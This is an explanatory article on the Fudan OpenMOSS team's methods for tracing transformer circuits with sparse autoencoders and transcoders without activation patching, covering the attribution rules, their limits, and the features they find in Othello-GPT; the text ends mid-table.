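# Fudan OpenMOSS's methods for tracing circuits with sparse dictionaries and splitting attention into sparse heads

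## What is a circuit in a transformer, and what did the Fudan team set out to find?

A circuit is a part of a neural network's computation that is responsible for a particular behavior, such as completing a phrase or picking a legal move in a board game. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for circuits to work out, from a trained network's internal numbers, which algorithm it runs. Since February 2024, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai has published a series of methods for finding circuits in transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models.

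### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, gives each token that might come next a score called a logit. It first turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding. A stack of layers then adds to that vector, one layer after another, and a final matrix turns the result into logits. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a matrix. (A normalisation step comes before each reading, but up to a scaling factor it can be merged into the neighbouring weights.) So what a late layer reads splits exactly into contributions from earlier ones, and most of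 the arithmetic of circuit tracing depends on this.

Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers carry information from one position to another. Each consists of several heads, which run in parallel and whose outputs add up, and the work of a head separates into two parts. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines which position attends to which:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\right)$$

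Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at the current position $i$, $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ (the same one or an earlier one), and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices that the model learned in training. The softmax function turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what the head moves once those weights are in place:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

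An induction head uses both circuits. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and "Harry" later appears again. The QK circuit gives a high weight to the position just after the first "Harry", and the OV circuit copies "Potter" from there, which raises the logit of "Potter" as the next token. With the attention weights held fixed, the OV formula is linear, so if a vector is the sum of two parts, its output is the sum of the outputs for each part. The QK formula is not linear, because softmax makes every weight depend on the scores of all the other positions.

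Multilayer perceptrons, or MLP layers, work on one position at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get the inputs of a large set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. It passes each neuron's input through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

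ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone; many models use a smoother function with a similar shape. This nonlinearity makes it hard to divide credit for an output among the inputs. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) outputs 1 when *a* and *b* are both 1, but 0 if either drops to 0, so no fixed shares for *a* and *b* add up to the right output in every case. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis and called the omission a major weakness. The omission is large because these layers hold more than half of a typical transformer's parameters.

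### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Even a complete account of heads and neurons might explain little, because a neuron often has no single meaning. Researchers have found one that is active for both academic citations and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that tends to stand for one recognisable thing. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a team at Anthropic trained very small networks and showed that they do this when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. The features then interfere with one another, because a space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and beyond that number some must overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with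 three colours in two dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that tries to undo superposition. It rebuilds an activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary from the activations themselves, with no human labels. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, write it as

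$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The encoder $W_E$, with its bias $b_E$, turns the activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero. Each column of the decoder $W_D$ is the direction of one feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed activation. Training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, on the total strength of the active features.

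Suppose the three colours are directions 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (1.5, 0.87) is then 2 parts red plus 1 part green. It is also 3 parts red, 2 green and 1 blue, because equal amounts of the three cancel out. Both descriptions rebuild the activation perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the loss is 0.3 for the short description and 0.6 for the long one.

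The short description can be hard to find. If the encoder measures only how far the activation points along each colour, with no bias, it gets 1.5 for red and 0 for green, because the two units of red exactly cancel the one unit of green. It then rebuilds (1.5, 0) and misses the second coordinate. Real activation spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular and the interference is much milder. Some error nearly always remains, though, and researchers have to say what happens to it if they want to describe a circuit honestly.

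### Circuits and activation patching

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a now common definition of a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph. The nodes are features or components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, and the edges represent the flow of information between them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an artificial example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in one layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer takes the mixture of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The nodes are the two embeddings, the head, the neuron and the logit, and nothing else in the model matters. This circuit runs from input tokens to an output, but a local circuit can stop earlier, at a feature in the middle of the model whose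 activation researchers want to explain.

Some definitions are stricter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit as a small set of components or connections that, if kept, recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task under a stated intervention. This matters for the Fudan work because its graphs come chiefly from attribution, which divides the value of an output or feature among its upstream contributors without intervening on the model. Such a graph is a subgraph by construction, but attribution alone doesn't establish that it would pass an intervention test.

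The standard intervention is activation patching, in which researchers replace an internal activation with another value and rerun the model to see what changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe it as three runs in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its internal activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output, "Rome".
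3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the third run moves the answer towards "Paris", the patched component probably carries information about the landmark. Repeating the third run for every component shows which ones affect the answer.

Patching gives causal evidence, which is why *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as an indispensable tool, but it needs care. In the Nobel example, suppose an experimenter runs a prompt of random words and restores one activation at a time. Restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". The head therefore looks irrelevant, although the circuit cannot work without it. Patching in the opposite direction, from the random prompt into the correct one, reveals both the neuron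 and the head. Backup heads can also mislead the experimenter, because they do little until another head fails and then take over much of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation replaced about 0.7 of the lost effect, so the experimenter would see only the other 0.3.

A full sweep also takes a lot of compute, since the model has to run once per component. That is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model that researchers often use for such tests, but much less so when the components are dictionary features. Researchers can use gradient-based approximations to narrow down the candidates, then check those by exact patching.

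### The OpenMOSS team and its work

The Fudan team started from that last difficulty. Sparse autoencoders had given researchers interpretable features, but in very large numbers. Even in the team's small test model, about 1,000 features were active in each residual stream. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) asked how to find the circuits connecting these features. The team wanted to calculate each feature's contribution from the model's weights and activations, without patching. They recommended this as an efficient alternative to patching, but did not claim it was overwhelmingly better.

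Zhengfu He leads the interpretability project within OpenMOSS. Xipeng Qiu, the professor who heads the whole team, is the senior author of the main papers. OpenMOSS also builds and releases its own speech, audio and video models. By April 2025 the interpretability papers listed the Shanghai Innovation Institute as an affiliation alongside Fudan, and OpenMOSS now describes itself as a research group under that institute, working closely with the university.

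The team keeps a dated record of its publications with OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, its open-source software for training and studying sparse dictionaries. Four entries matter most here:

- 19 February 2024: the paper by He and colleagues on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello.
- 22 May 2024: the paper by Ge and colleagues on linear computation graphs, which brought in transcoders, sparse substitutes for MLP layers, and applied them to GPT-2 Small.
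- 29 April 2025: Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, which replaces the few heads of an attention layer with thousands of much simpler ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, introduced it, and the paper went on to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.
- 12 February 2026: complete replacement models, which combine transcoders with Lorsa so that sparse parts stand in for both kinds of layer. By 21 April, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced, anyone could generate circuit graphs this way on the interpretability website Neuronpedia, for Alibaba's language model Qwen3-1.7B.

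Researchers in the United States were doing similar work. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda also published *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* in 2024. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with a related component and graphed the computation behind single prompts. Lin and colleagues present the complete replacement models as an extension of Anthropic's work, though the Fudan team had been tracing circuits through transcoders since May 2024.

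Whether the Fudan methods explain more of a model's computation than comparable Western ones matters more than who came first. A method can explain more by covering parts of the model that others leave unexplained, especially attention, or by using sparse substitutes that reproduce the model with less error. It could easily improve coverage while increasing error, or the reverse.

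## How can a circuit be traced without activation patching?

He et al. trace a circuit backwards from the logit, feature or attention score they want to explain. They write its value as a sum of contributions from features lower in the model and keep the largest ones. They then explain each of those features in the same way, and can continue down to the token embeddings. The numbers all come from an ordinary run of the model.

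A transformer is not linear, though, so most values inside it are not sums of separate contributions. The team therefore fixes the normalisation scaling factors, the attention weights, and the gates that determine how much each MLP neuron passes on at the values they took in the run. The rest of the computation is then linear and can be split into separate contributions. Because the circuit doesn't explain how the fixed quantities were set, it explains less when more of the model's computation goes into setting them.

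### Where to train the dictionaries

Other researchers had trained sparse dictionaries on word embeddings, on the residual stream between layers, and on the hidden neurons of MLP layers. Zhengfu He and colleagues argued for decomposing each vector added to the residual stream, which means the embedding and the output of every attention and MLP layer. Since the stream is the sum of these vectors, splitting them into features also splits the stream, and shows which layer wrote each feature.

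Decomposing the stream itself would give features that represent whatever the model has computed so far, but a single dictionary for all depths would have to fit activations whose distribution changes from the early layers to the late ones. With a separate dictionary at each depth, the streams before and after a layer would be described with different features. To find what the layer added, a researcher would have to work out which features in the two lists correspond, then subtract one list from the other.

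Hidden neurons have other drawbacks. There are so many that the team estimates a dictionary for them needs 4 to 16 times as many parameters as one for the layer's output. Some of the dictionary's features might also have no effect on the rest of the model. In the team's small Othello model, the second matrix of an MLP layer turns 512 neuron values into 128 numbers, so it sends a space of at least 384 dimensions to zero, along with any features in that space.

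Later work provides partial evidence against the team's choice. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic considered a similar arrangement in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), with dictionaries on attention outputs and sparse replacements for the MLP layers. They found that reconstruction errors accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer until unexplained error dominated the attributions. They chose dictionaries for the residual stream instead, although this meant that attributions through MLP layers were no longer linear.

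### Fixing the scale of the stream

Before a layer reads the stream, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The subtraction is linear, but the division isn't, because the standard deviation depends on all the contributions together. He and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a constant, equal to its value in the run, as was already common in circuit research. LayerNorm's output stays exactly the same, and each contribution can now go through it separately.

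Suppose the stream is (4, −4), the sum of (3, −3) from one feature and (1, −1) from another. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 4, so the normalised vector is (1, −1). If we hold the standard deviation fixed at 4, the first feature contributes (0.75, −0.75) and the second contributes (0.25, −0.25).

### What an attention head moves

With the attention weights fixed, the OV circuit is linear too. Let $e$ be the row of the encoder that detects some feature in an attention layer's output, the target. A lower feature $k$ has direction $d_k$ and is active with strength $c_k$ at position $j$. Through one head, it contributes the following amount to the target at position $i$:

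$$A_{ij}\; c_k \left(e^{\top} W_O W_V\, d_k\right)$$

Once the normalisation scale is fixed, the factor in brackets depends only on the weights of the model and the dictionaries. It measures how strongly the head turns feature $k$ into the target. The sum over all heads, positions and features, plus the encoder's bias, gives the target's strength before the ReLU, except for what the lower dictionaries do not reconstruct.

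Take the "Harry Potter" text again. Suppose that the target, at the second "Harry", is a feature for "Potter comes next", and that one head gives a weight of 0.8 to "Potter" and 0.2 to the first "Harry". Suppose also that three lower features matter:

- A "Potter" feature at the position of "Potter" has strength 2 and a bracketed factor of 1.5, so it contributes 0.8 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.4.
- A "surname" feature at the same position has strength 1 and a factor of −0.5, so it contributes −0.4.
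- A "Harry" feature at the first "Harry" has strength 2 and a factor of 0.25, so it contributes 0.1.

The total is 2.1. If the encoder's bias is −0.6, the target activates with strength 1.5, and almost all of that comes from the "Potter" feature.

### Why a head attends where it does

The OV rule takes the weight of 0.8 as given. To explain it, He and colleagues go back to the attention score, the number that goes into the softmax. The score multiplies the stream at the current position by the stream at the other position, so it is bilinear, meaning linear in each of the two when the other stays fixed. If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

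$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j \;\approx\; \sum_{k}\sum_{l} c_k\, c'_l \left(d_k^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_l\right)$$

Here $c_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ at the current position $i$, and $c'_l$ is the strength of feature $l$ at position $j$. In the example, suppose the second "Harry" has a "Harry" feature of strength 2 and a "first name" feature of strength 1, and "Potter" has a "previous token was Harry" feature of strength 1.5 and the "surname" feature of strength 1. The bracketed factors for the four pairs are invented, as before.

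| Feature at the second "Harry" | Feature at "Potter" | Factor | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harry" (2) | "previous token was Harry" (1.5) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "Harry" (2) | "surname" (1) | 0 | 0 |
| "first name" (1) | "previous token was Harry" (1.5) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "first name" (1) | "surname" (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The score is 3.8, and most of it comes from the match between the current "Harry" and the "Harry" just before "Potter". A real score has far more terms. The Othello model has about 1,000 active features on each side, which makes about a million pairs, so the rule is useful only if a few pairs contribute most of the score.

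### Approximate Direct Contribution for MLP layers

No such identity exists for MLP layers, because of the neurons' nonlinear function. He and colleagues use the fact that the common choices (ReLU, GELU and SiLU) all have the form $z \cdot \sigma(z)$, an input multiplied by a gate. For ReLU the gate is 1 when the input is positive and 0 otherwise; for the others it rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The team fixes every gate at its value in the run and splits only the input. The result is the Approximate Direct Contribution, or ADC, of a lower feature to a feature in the MLP layer's output:

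$$\mathrm{ADC}(c_k d_k) = e^{\top} W_{\text{out}}\left[\left(W_{\text{in}}\, c_k d_k\right) \odot \sigma\!\left(W_{\text{in}}\, x\right)\right]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each neuron's input from feature $k$ is multiplied by that neuron's gate. The gate depends on the whole stream $x$, and therefore on all the features together.

The neuron in the earlier example computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1). When *a* and *b* are both 1, its input is 1 and its gate is open. ADC assigns 1 to *a*, 1 to *b* and −1 to the constant, which add up to the correct output of 1. If *b* drops to 0, the gate closes and all the shares become 0, which matches the new output of 0. No fixed set of shares would add up to the correct output in both cases, but ADC recomputes the shares for each input.

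ADC is approximate because the gate would often change if a feature were absent. Suppose one feature raises a ReLU neuron's input by 3 and another lowers it by 1. The output is 2, and ADC gives the features 3 and −1. Without the first feature, the input would be −1 and the output 0, so the output would drop by 2, not 3. Ge and colleagues removed this approximation three months later by replacing the MLP layers with transcoders.

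### Cost and accuracy compared with patching

Tracing without patching can be compared with two kinds of patching. In what the team calls causal patching, an experimenter removes one lower feature and recomputes everything after it. In direct patching, the experimenter removes the feature only from the input of the module that produces the target, and reruns only that module. Testing *n* lower features takes on the order of *n* runs of the whole model with causal patching, or *n* runs of one module with direct patching.

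He and colleagues say their method needs the same order of computation as direct patching, so by their comparison it saves computation only over causal patching. (Their introduction says the computation needed for patching is quadratic, but their comparison of the methods has it growing in proportion to *n*.) The fixed quantities allow a further reduction because the gates are the same for every lower feature. A program can multiply out the matrices between the stream and the target once, and each feature then needs only one dot product.

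The OV and QK rules should in theory give the same contributions as direct patching, because it intervenes on the same linear and bilinear expressions. For ADC, the team tested the agreement on 10 random games, picking the three most active features in each of the model's six MLP layers, 180 features in all. For each feature, they listed the top five contributors by each method. The number of contributors on both lists divided by the number on either averaged 0.68.

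The methods typically agreed on about four of the five, since two lists of five that share four members score 4/6, or 0.67. That is good agreement for such a simple rule. But the test covered only the most active features of a very small model, and it didn't compare the order or sizes of the contributions. It also used direct patching as the standard, so it didn't measure the effects of a change that spreads through the whole model.

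*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for fixing these quantities. Its rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. For transformers, the rules hold the same three quantities constant: the normalisation scale, the attention weights and the activation gates. *RelP* used these rules to predict the results of activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the predictions had a correlation of 0.956 with the real effects, against 0.006 for a standard gradient-based approximation. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. These experiments tested whole components rather than dictionary features, but they suggest that fixing the gates also works in real language models, not only in a board-game model.

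### Distribution shift

He and colleagues also argued that patching puts a model into states it never reaches on its own, whereas their method uses only activations that actually occurred. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, confirmed that several common interventions do this. For example, suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) into (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc because it lies about 1.41*r* from the centre.

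Moving an activation to an unusual value often does no harm, because the change is in directions that don't affect later layers. But it can set off a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs, and that pathway may happen to produce the answer the experimenter expected. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often this happens. They planted such pathways in four language models to create known cases of interventions succeeding for the wrong reason, then used these cases to evaluate a detector. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the detector flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions. It flagged about 30% in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, where an optimiser searched for a way to change the model's choice of verb but was barred from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

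The detector is unreliable when every neuron in a hidden pathway stays within its normal range, so the true rates could be higher. Still, ordinary patching seems to mislead this way much less often than one might expect from the 2024 argument. Distribution shift is only a weak reason to give up patching, though it is a good reason to be careful with optimised interventions.

### The hydra effect

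A bigger problem for patching is self-repair, the kind of compensation that backup heads provide. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts that call for factual knowledge. When they removed an attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer than before, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored most of the lost logit.

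Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect on a smaller scale when they removed single attention heads while several models processed ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution. Possibly 30% of the repair came from LayerNorm alone.

The stream (4, −4) shows how LayerNorm can do this. It normalises to (1, −1). Removing the larger feature leaves (1, −1), which has a standard deviation of 1 and so stays the same after normalisation. Attribution with the standard deviation held fixed gives the larger feature three quarters of the credit, even though removing it doesn't change the normalised stream. Real cases are much less extreme, but small changes in scale matter because they multiply the whole logit. A 2% change in scale shifts a logit of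 15 by 0.3.

The Fudan method does not trigger self-repair because it removes no components. It measures what McGrath and colleagues call a component's direct effect on an output logit, which is the part that travels straight from the component to the output while everything else stays fixed. Removing a component measures its total effect, which also includes how later components respond. If a head supplies most of a logit and a backup component would replace it after removal, the direct effect is large and the total effect is small. Both numbers are correct, but an attribution graph does not show that the backup exists.

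### What the three rules miss

The QK rule explains scores, but the model uses the softmax weights, which depend on the scores of all the other positions. In the "Harry Potter" example, suppose the first "Harry" scores 2.4. The softmax then turns 3.8 and 2.4 into weights of about 0.8 and 0.2. If the first "Harry" had also scored 3.8, both weights would be 0.5, and the "Potter" feature would contribute 1.5 to the target instead of 2.4, even though none of the four pairs in the table would have changed. He and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not explain the relative strength of scores. Kamath and colleagues split scores the same way in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and met the same limit. They can list the contributions at every position, including the negative ones, but someone has to look through them by hand to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere.

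ADC misses features that work by switching neurons off. Suppose a neuron lowers the target when active. Other inputs add 1 to the neuron's input and feature *a* subtracts 2, so the total is −1, the neuron's gate is closed, and ADC assigns no contribution to *a*. Without *a*, the neuron would output 1 and the target would fall. Direct patching would detect this effect. The team argues that the error is limited because silencing neurons that lower a feature can raise it only up to a level set by constant terms, and these terms contributed little in most of the features they examined.

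They did find exceptions. For one feature in a late MLP layer, ADC named two constants as the main contributors. He and colleagues suspected an OR gate, in which either of two inputs is enough. Their formula for it follows *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023):

$$c = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

When *a* and *b* are both 1, the neuron's input is −1, so the neuron is inactive and ADC attributes the whole output of 1 to the constant and none to *a* or *b*. Removing either input alone doesn't reveal its role either, because the neuron's input rises only to 0 and *c* stays at 1. *c* falls to 0 only when both are removed. In a toy transformer built around an OR gate like this one, the patching algorithm proposed in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* found only one of the two inputs. It discarded the first one it tested and then had to keep the other,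 because the output now depended on it. A gradient-based method found neither.

Patching can identify both inputs of an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an experimenter can start from a run in which both inputs are off and switch on one at a time. Either input then raises the output *c* from 0 to 1. He et al. conclude that patching, like their own method, cannot in theory identify both inputs, but this is true only of patching that removes one input at a time. For an AND gate such as ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), removing either input when both are on lowers the output to 0, while switching on one input when both are off has no effect.

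| Gate | ADC of each input, both on | Drop when one input is removed, both on | Rise when one input is added, both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

ADC gives the same result as removal on both gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, therefore combine the two directions of patching. Connections found only by corrupting a normal run belong to AND gates, those found only by restoring a corrupted run belong to OR gates, and those found both ways have additive effects. They found that OR gates in language models usually join several backup paths for the same function. Attribution is then likely to miss inputs where a model has redundancy, which makes the blind spot more serious.

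### Attribution and causes

Most causal methods in interpretability use a counterfactual definition of cause, in which *a* caused *c* if *c* would not have happened without *a*. Attribution instead measures how much each feature contributed to the value of *c* in a particular run. Removing a feature with a large share may not matter, as the LayerNorm example shows. A feature with a share of zero may still be relevant, because it may have closed a gate or drawn a head's attention to the right position.

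Removal can also mislead. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses a philosopher's example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a simple counterfactual test finds that neither rock broke it. Mueller also considers theories in which a cause passes a conserved quantity on to its effect. Attribution resembles these theories because it divides a fixed total among each value's inputs. But a correct total does not guarantee a correct division. For the AND gate, shares of 1, 1 and −1 add up to the output of 1, and so do shares of ½, ½ and 0. Choosing between them requires further argument, such as a comparison with patching.

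Another difficulty is that, in a longer chain, the first feature may not affect the output even when every link is strong. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. It would be odd to conclude that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Similarly, a feature can contribute strongly to a second feature, and the second to a logit, while the first makes no difference to the logit because it also triggers something that cancels the effect. Mueller advises reading each edge of a circuit as a claim only about the two nodes it connects. Testing whether a whole path matters to the output requires an intervention.

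Local edges are still useful because they can show what feeds into a feature. An earlier circuit for how Pythia-70M continues a numbered list contained a feature for "next item in the sequence" with no inputs, because the search had kept only components with a measurable effect on the final answer. Mueller made that feature the target, much as He and colleagues do with the features in their Othello model. The new circuit showed number detectors feeding into detectors for lists of numbers, which fed into detectors for increasing sequences.

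## What did the method find inside Othello-GPT?

He and colleagues tested their attribution rules on Othello-GPT, which takes the list of moves in a game so far and predicts the next one. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

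Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built the first Othello-GPT to find out whether a network that predicts sequences only memorises statistical patterns or also represents the process that produces them. Most of their experiments used games of random legal moves, so the model had no strategy to learn. Each token stands for one of the 60 squares that are empty at the start, when four discs fill the centre. The model never receives the board or the rules, but the legal moves depend on the colours of the discs already on the board. Othello-GPT is a good test bed for interpretability because anyone can compute the true board after every move and compare it with what the network represents.

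The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

### Reading the board with probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use one direction per class, had error rates above 20%, while probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. The team then edited the activations until a probe classified one disc as a different colour. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, which is causal evidence that the network uses the representation.

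Othello-GPT's representation of the board turned out to be linear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "theirs", and the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to above 99%. Because the players alternate turns, a direction that means "mine" stands for black after one move and white after the next, so a linear probe for black would need opposite signs on alternate moves.

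Nanda and colleagues could also change the colour of a disc by adding one of these directions to the residual stream. The model's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors per board when scored against the edited board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The researchers found another direction for discs that the latest move had flipped, and attention heads that attend only to one player's moves.

These results don't depend much on the network's size. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported that a linear probe works even in a one-layer Othello-GPT. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven existing language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout.

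### The Fudan model and its features

He and colleagues trained a smaller Othello-GPT on about a billion game sequences. It has 6 layers, a residual stream of width 128 and 1.2 million parameters, compared with 8 layers, a width of 512 and about 25 million parameters in the original. They left out dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, because it encourages a network to keep redundant copies of its features. About 99.5% of the model's moves are legal, a slightly lower share than in the original.

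The team then trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the output of each attention and MLP layer. They named each feature by its layer, counted from 0, then A for attention or M for MLP, then a number, so L2A474 is feature 474 in the attention output of layer 2. To interpret a feature, they collected the 2,048 board states that activated it most, out of 1.2 million, and plotted statistics such as the latest move, the legal squares and the colour of each disc. The latest move was f-1 in all 2,048 states for L0A622, so they labelled that feature "current move = f-1".

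They found four main kinds of feature. "Mine" in their paper is the colour of the player who has just moved.

| Kind of feature | Where the team found it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current move | Mainly layer 0, with some in the MLP outputs of layers 1 to 3 | L0M996: the move was a-4 and flipped the disc above |
| Board state | From the attention output of layer 1 to the MLP output of layer 4 | L1A626: f-1 is the opponent's |
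| Empty square | Attention output of layer 5 | L5A336: c-3 is empty |
| Legal move | MLP output of layer 5 | L5M733: b-3 is legal |

The features appear in the order one would expect from the probing results. Early layers represent the latest move, middle layers represent the board, and the last MLP layer represents the legal moves, with features that directly raise the logits of those moves. He and colleagues conclude that their dictionaries find every type of feature that probes had found, without labels. But it is much easier to find some features of each type than to find one for every square.

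### How good are the dictionaries?

About 75% of the features in each dictionary were dead: they never activated in 50,000 inputs. That leaves roughly 256 live features for a 128-dimensional space. In the late MLP layers, the average number of active features (the L0) was close to 128, so about half of the live features were active at once. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but this is weak evidence of the dictionaries' quality in the late layers, since any 128 independent directions can rebuild every vector in a 128-dimensional space.

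He and colleagues suspected they had set the sparsity penalty too low. They also argued that Othello is denser than language, because the model has to describe the whole board at once. For comparison, they cited a dictionary for a 512-dimensional layer of a language model in which only 10 to 20 features were typically active.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, later scored dictionaries against the true board. They trained more than 500 on the residual stream of the original Othello-GPT and compared the features with 128 facts about whether a certain square holds a disc of a certain colour. For each fact, they took the F1 score of the feature that detected it best, and they called the average of these scores coverage. F1 combines precision (how often the fact is true when the feature is active) with recall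 (how often the feature is active when the fact is true). The best dictionary had a coverage of 0.52, compared with 0.99 for linear probes and 0.27 for a dictionary trained on a network with random weights.

A second score combines many features, predicting a disc on a square if any active feature has at least 95% precision for that disc. The best dictionary reached 0.95 on this score, still behind the probes but much closer to them than on the first.

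The two scores are consistent if many features stand for groups of squares. For example, a feature for "c-3 and d-4 are both mine" is always right about c-3 when it is active, but it is inactive whenever d-4 isn't mine. If it is active on 35% of the boards where c-3 is mine, its F1 score for c-3 is only 0.52. A set of such features can describe the board well without containing one feature per square. This supports the claim that dictionaries recover board information, but it also means a circuit built from them will be less tidy than one built from probe directions. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a much lower count from a 2024 report, in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features.

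### Assembling the board around one square

For their main example, He and colleagues ran the model on a randomly chosen game and examined the position at move 8. White had just played b-4 and flipped the disc on c-3. (Rows run from a to h and columns from 0 to 7, as in the paper's diagram.) The most active feature in the attention output of layer 2 was L2A474, which represents a board where d-2, c-3 and d-4 are "mine" (here white) and c-2, d-3 and e-4 are the opponent's.

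By the OV rule, the three largest contributors to L2A474 together cover all six squares:

| Position | Contributing feature | What it represents there | Head in layer 2 | Meaning at move 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 6, white | L1M179 | d-2 is mine | 5 | d-2 is mine |
| Move 7, black | L1M755 | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are mine | 2 | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are the opponent's |
| Move 8, white | L1M379 | c-3 and d-4 are mine | 5 | c-3 and d-4 are mine |

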